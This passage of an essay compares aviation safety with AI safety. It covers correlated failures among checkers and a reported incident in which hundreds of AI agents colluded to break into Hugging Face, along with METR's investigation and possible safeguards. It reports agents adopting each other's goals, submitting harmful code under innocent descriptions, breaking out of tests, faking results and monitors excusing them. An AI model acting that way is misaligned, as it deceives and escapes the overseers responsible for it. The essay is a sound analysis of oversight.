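The Volkswagen case took many people who all went along with the fraud. Safety engineers usually count on people not to do this, which is one reason why they put two pilots in a cockpit. Suppose two checkers each miss one dangerous case in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same case

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

of the time, or once in a million cases.

Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's misses have a shared cause, such as a gap in the training they both received. If p is the rate at which each checker misses and β is the shared proportion, both miss

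βp + ((1 − β)p)²

of all cases. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about one in 10,000. A small overlap has made the pair about a hundred times worse than the simple multiplication suggests.

Adding more checkers of the same kind hardly helps. A third checker, or even a thousand, would reduce the second term almost to zero but leave the 0.0001 unchanged. The shared proportion of misses would have to fall to one in 1,000 to bring the joint rate down to one in 500,000, which is still twice the rate for independent checkers. By the rule of three, confirming that proportion would take about 3,000 misses by one checker with none shared by the other. At one miss per 1,000 cases, collecting that many misses would take about three million test cases.

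The same calculation applies to the guard systems that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. In the earlier example, a network did something dangerous once every 10,000 hours, and independent guards reduced disasters to one every billion hours. If 1% of the dangerous events also stop the guards from detecting them, a disaster happens about once every million hours.

Two copies of one model have the same weights, so if they receive exactly the same input and make no random choices, any failure in one will also occur in the other. In practice, agents start from different tasks and add some randomness to their choices, which is partly why a few refused to join the attack. But they still share the tendencies their training produced. Waymo's recalls showed that cars running the same software can share flaws in driving skill, and copies of a model can share harmful motives in the same way. If one pilot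 in 100,000 would crash on purpose, an airline with 5,000 pilots probably employs none. If the airline flew every aircraft with copies of one network, a situation that led one copy to do something similar could lead all of them to do it.

The agents could also influence each other, which a simple calculation for isolated checkers leaves out. Within hours, one agent's discovery was available to hundreds of others, along with the idea that attacking Hugging Face was worthwhile. OpenAI lists the agents' adoption of each other's goals among the causes of the incident. The evidence can't show how much of their agreement came from shared weights and how much from the messages. Some of the attackers were copies of a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so agents didn't need identical weights to join, but the two models may have shared much of their training.

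Even the investigation had this weakness. METR had more than 1,000 very long transcripts, too many to read by hand, so it used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although that model had taken part in the attack. The copies often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. One didn't clearly state that an agent that submitted harmful code under an innocent description had been malicious and deceptive. METR found no sign that the copies had lied, but says it can't rule this out. An unrelated model might have made just as many mistakes, but there would be less reason to expect it to excuse the same behaviour.

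People's errors aren't independent either. In November 2001 an American Airlines co-pilot pushed the rudder back and forth so hard in turbulence that the Airbus lost its tail fin, and 265 people died. US investigators partly blamed the airline's training course, which other pilots had also taken. Shared culture can have a similar effect, for instance when junior pilots have learned not to contradict a captain. Still, two pilots differ in their upbringing, their bodies and their experiences since training, so a depression in one doesn't spread to every other graduate of the same flight school.

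### Which safeguards could carry over to machines

We still fly despite the possibility of a pilot like Lubitz because we rely on much more than each pilot's good character. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue more generally that social norms and institutions make it tolerably safe to delegate tasks to other people, but don't yet constrain AI systems. For pilots, the institutions include licences, colleagues, confidential support, accident investigations and the courts. Some would be much easier to adapt to machines than others.

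Punishment is among the hardest safeguards to apply to AI agents. It works on people who have something to lose, which is why it couldn't deter Lubitz. The agents in METR's report had nothing comparable to a career or a family, and several took part in experiments that were likely to end their own runs or ruin their scores, because the results would help the others. Threatening to shut down one copy is unlikely to have much effect on such a group. Punishment can still deter the company behind the agents, which has money and a reputation to lose.

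Adding a checker is more promising, provided that it differs from the system it checks. An airline can't choose a co-pilot whose mind works on different principles, but engineers can pair a network with a person, a different kind of model or a few fixed rules. The low error consistency between people and some image networks would be an advantage here. The checker also has to be able to intervene, which the captain of flight 9525 couldn't do because he was locked out of the cockpit.

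Engineers could also give agents an acceptable way to stop. Lubitz concealed his illness partly because admitting it might have ended his career, and confidential support is meant to make such an admission less damaging. The agents' position was loosely similar, since they had impossible tasks and nothing to gain by saying so. Some considered reporting what they had seen but wrote that it wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and to train them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. OpenAI will have to test whether this training holds when hundreds of other agents are urging a model to continue.

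AI agents also seem to have some equivalent of workplace rules. OpenAI measured how often its model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold, with no change to the weights, when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers use. But a rate measured on separate agents is weak evidence of how a group will behave, because a single agent that finds a way out can leave directions for the rest.

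Supervisors can watch machines far more closely than they could decently watch people. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, whereas an airline cannot read its pilots' thoughts. This monitoring works only if models keep writing down what they are about to do and someone has time to respond. Voudouris and colleagues count limited attention among the main weaknesses of human supervision. METR, for example, had 1,300 transcripts to review. If they averaged a million tokens each, which is probably too low, one person reading eight hours a day would need more than 30 years to read them all.

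Accident investigation methods could be applied to AI almost unchanged. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of a test or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. Investigators of AI incidents can have better evidence than those who studied flight 9525, because they can read what each agent wrote before it acted and run the model again. But they lack the authority of the French investigators, who had a legal duty to find out why the aircraft crashed. METR worked at OpenAI's invitation, on questions and dates that OpenAI had agreed to, and couldn't run the model that did most of the damage.

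Investigators can also find failures among the people in charge. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know what this meant. Similarly, Lubitz's doctors knew that he was seriously ill while his airline kept him on the roster. The French investigators asked for rules on when a doctor must speak up. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.
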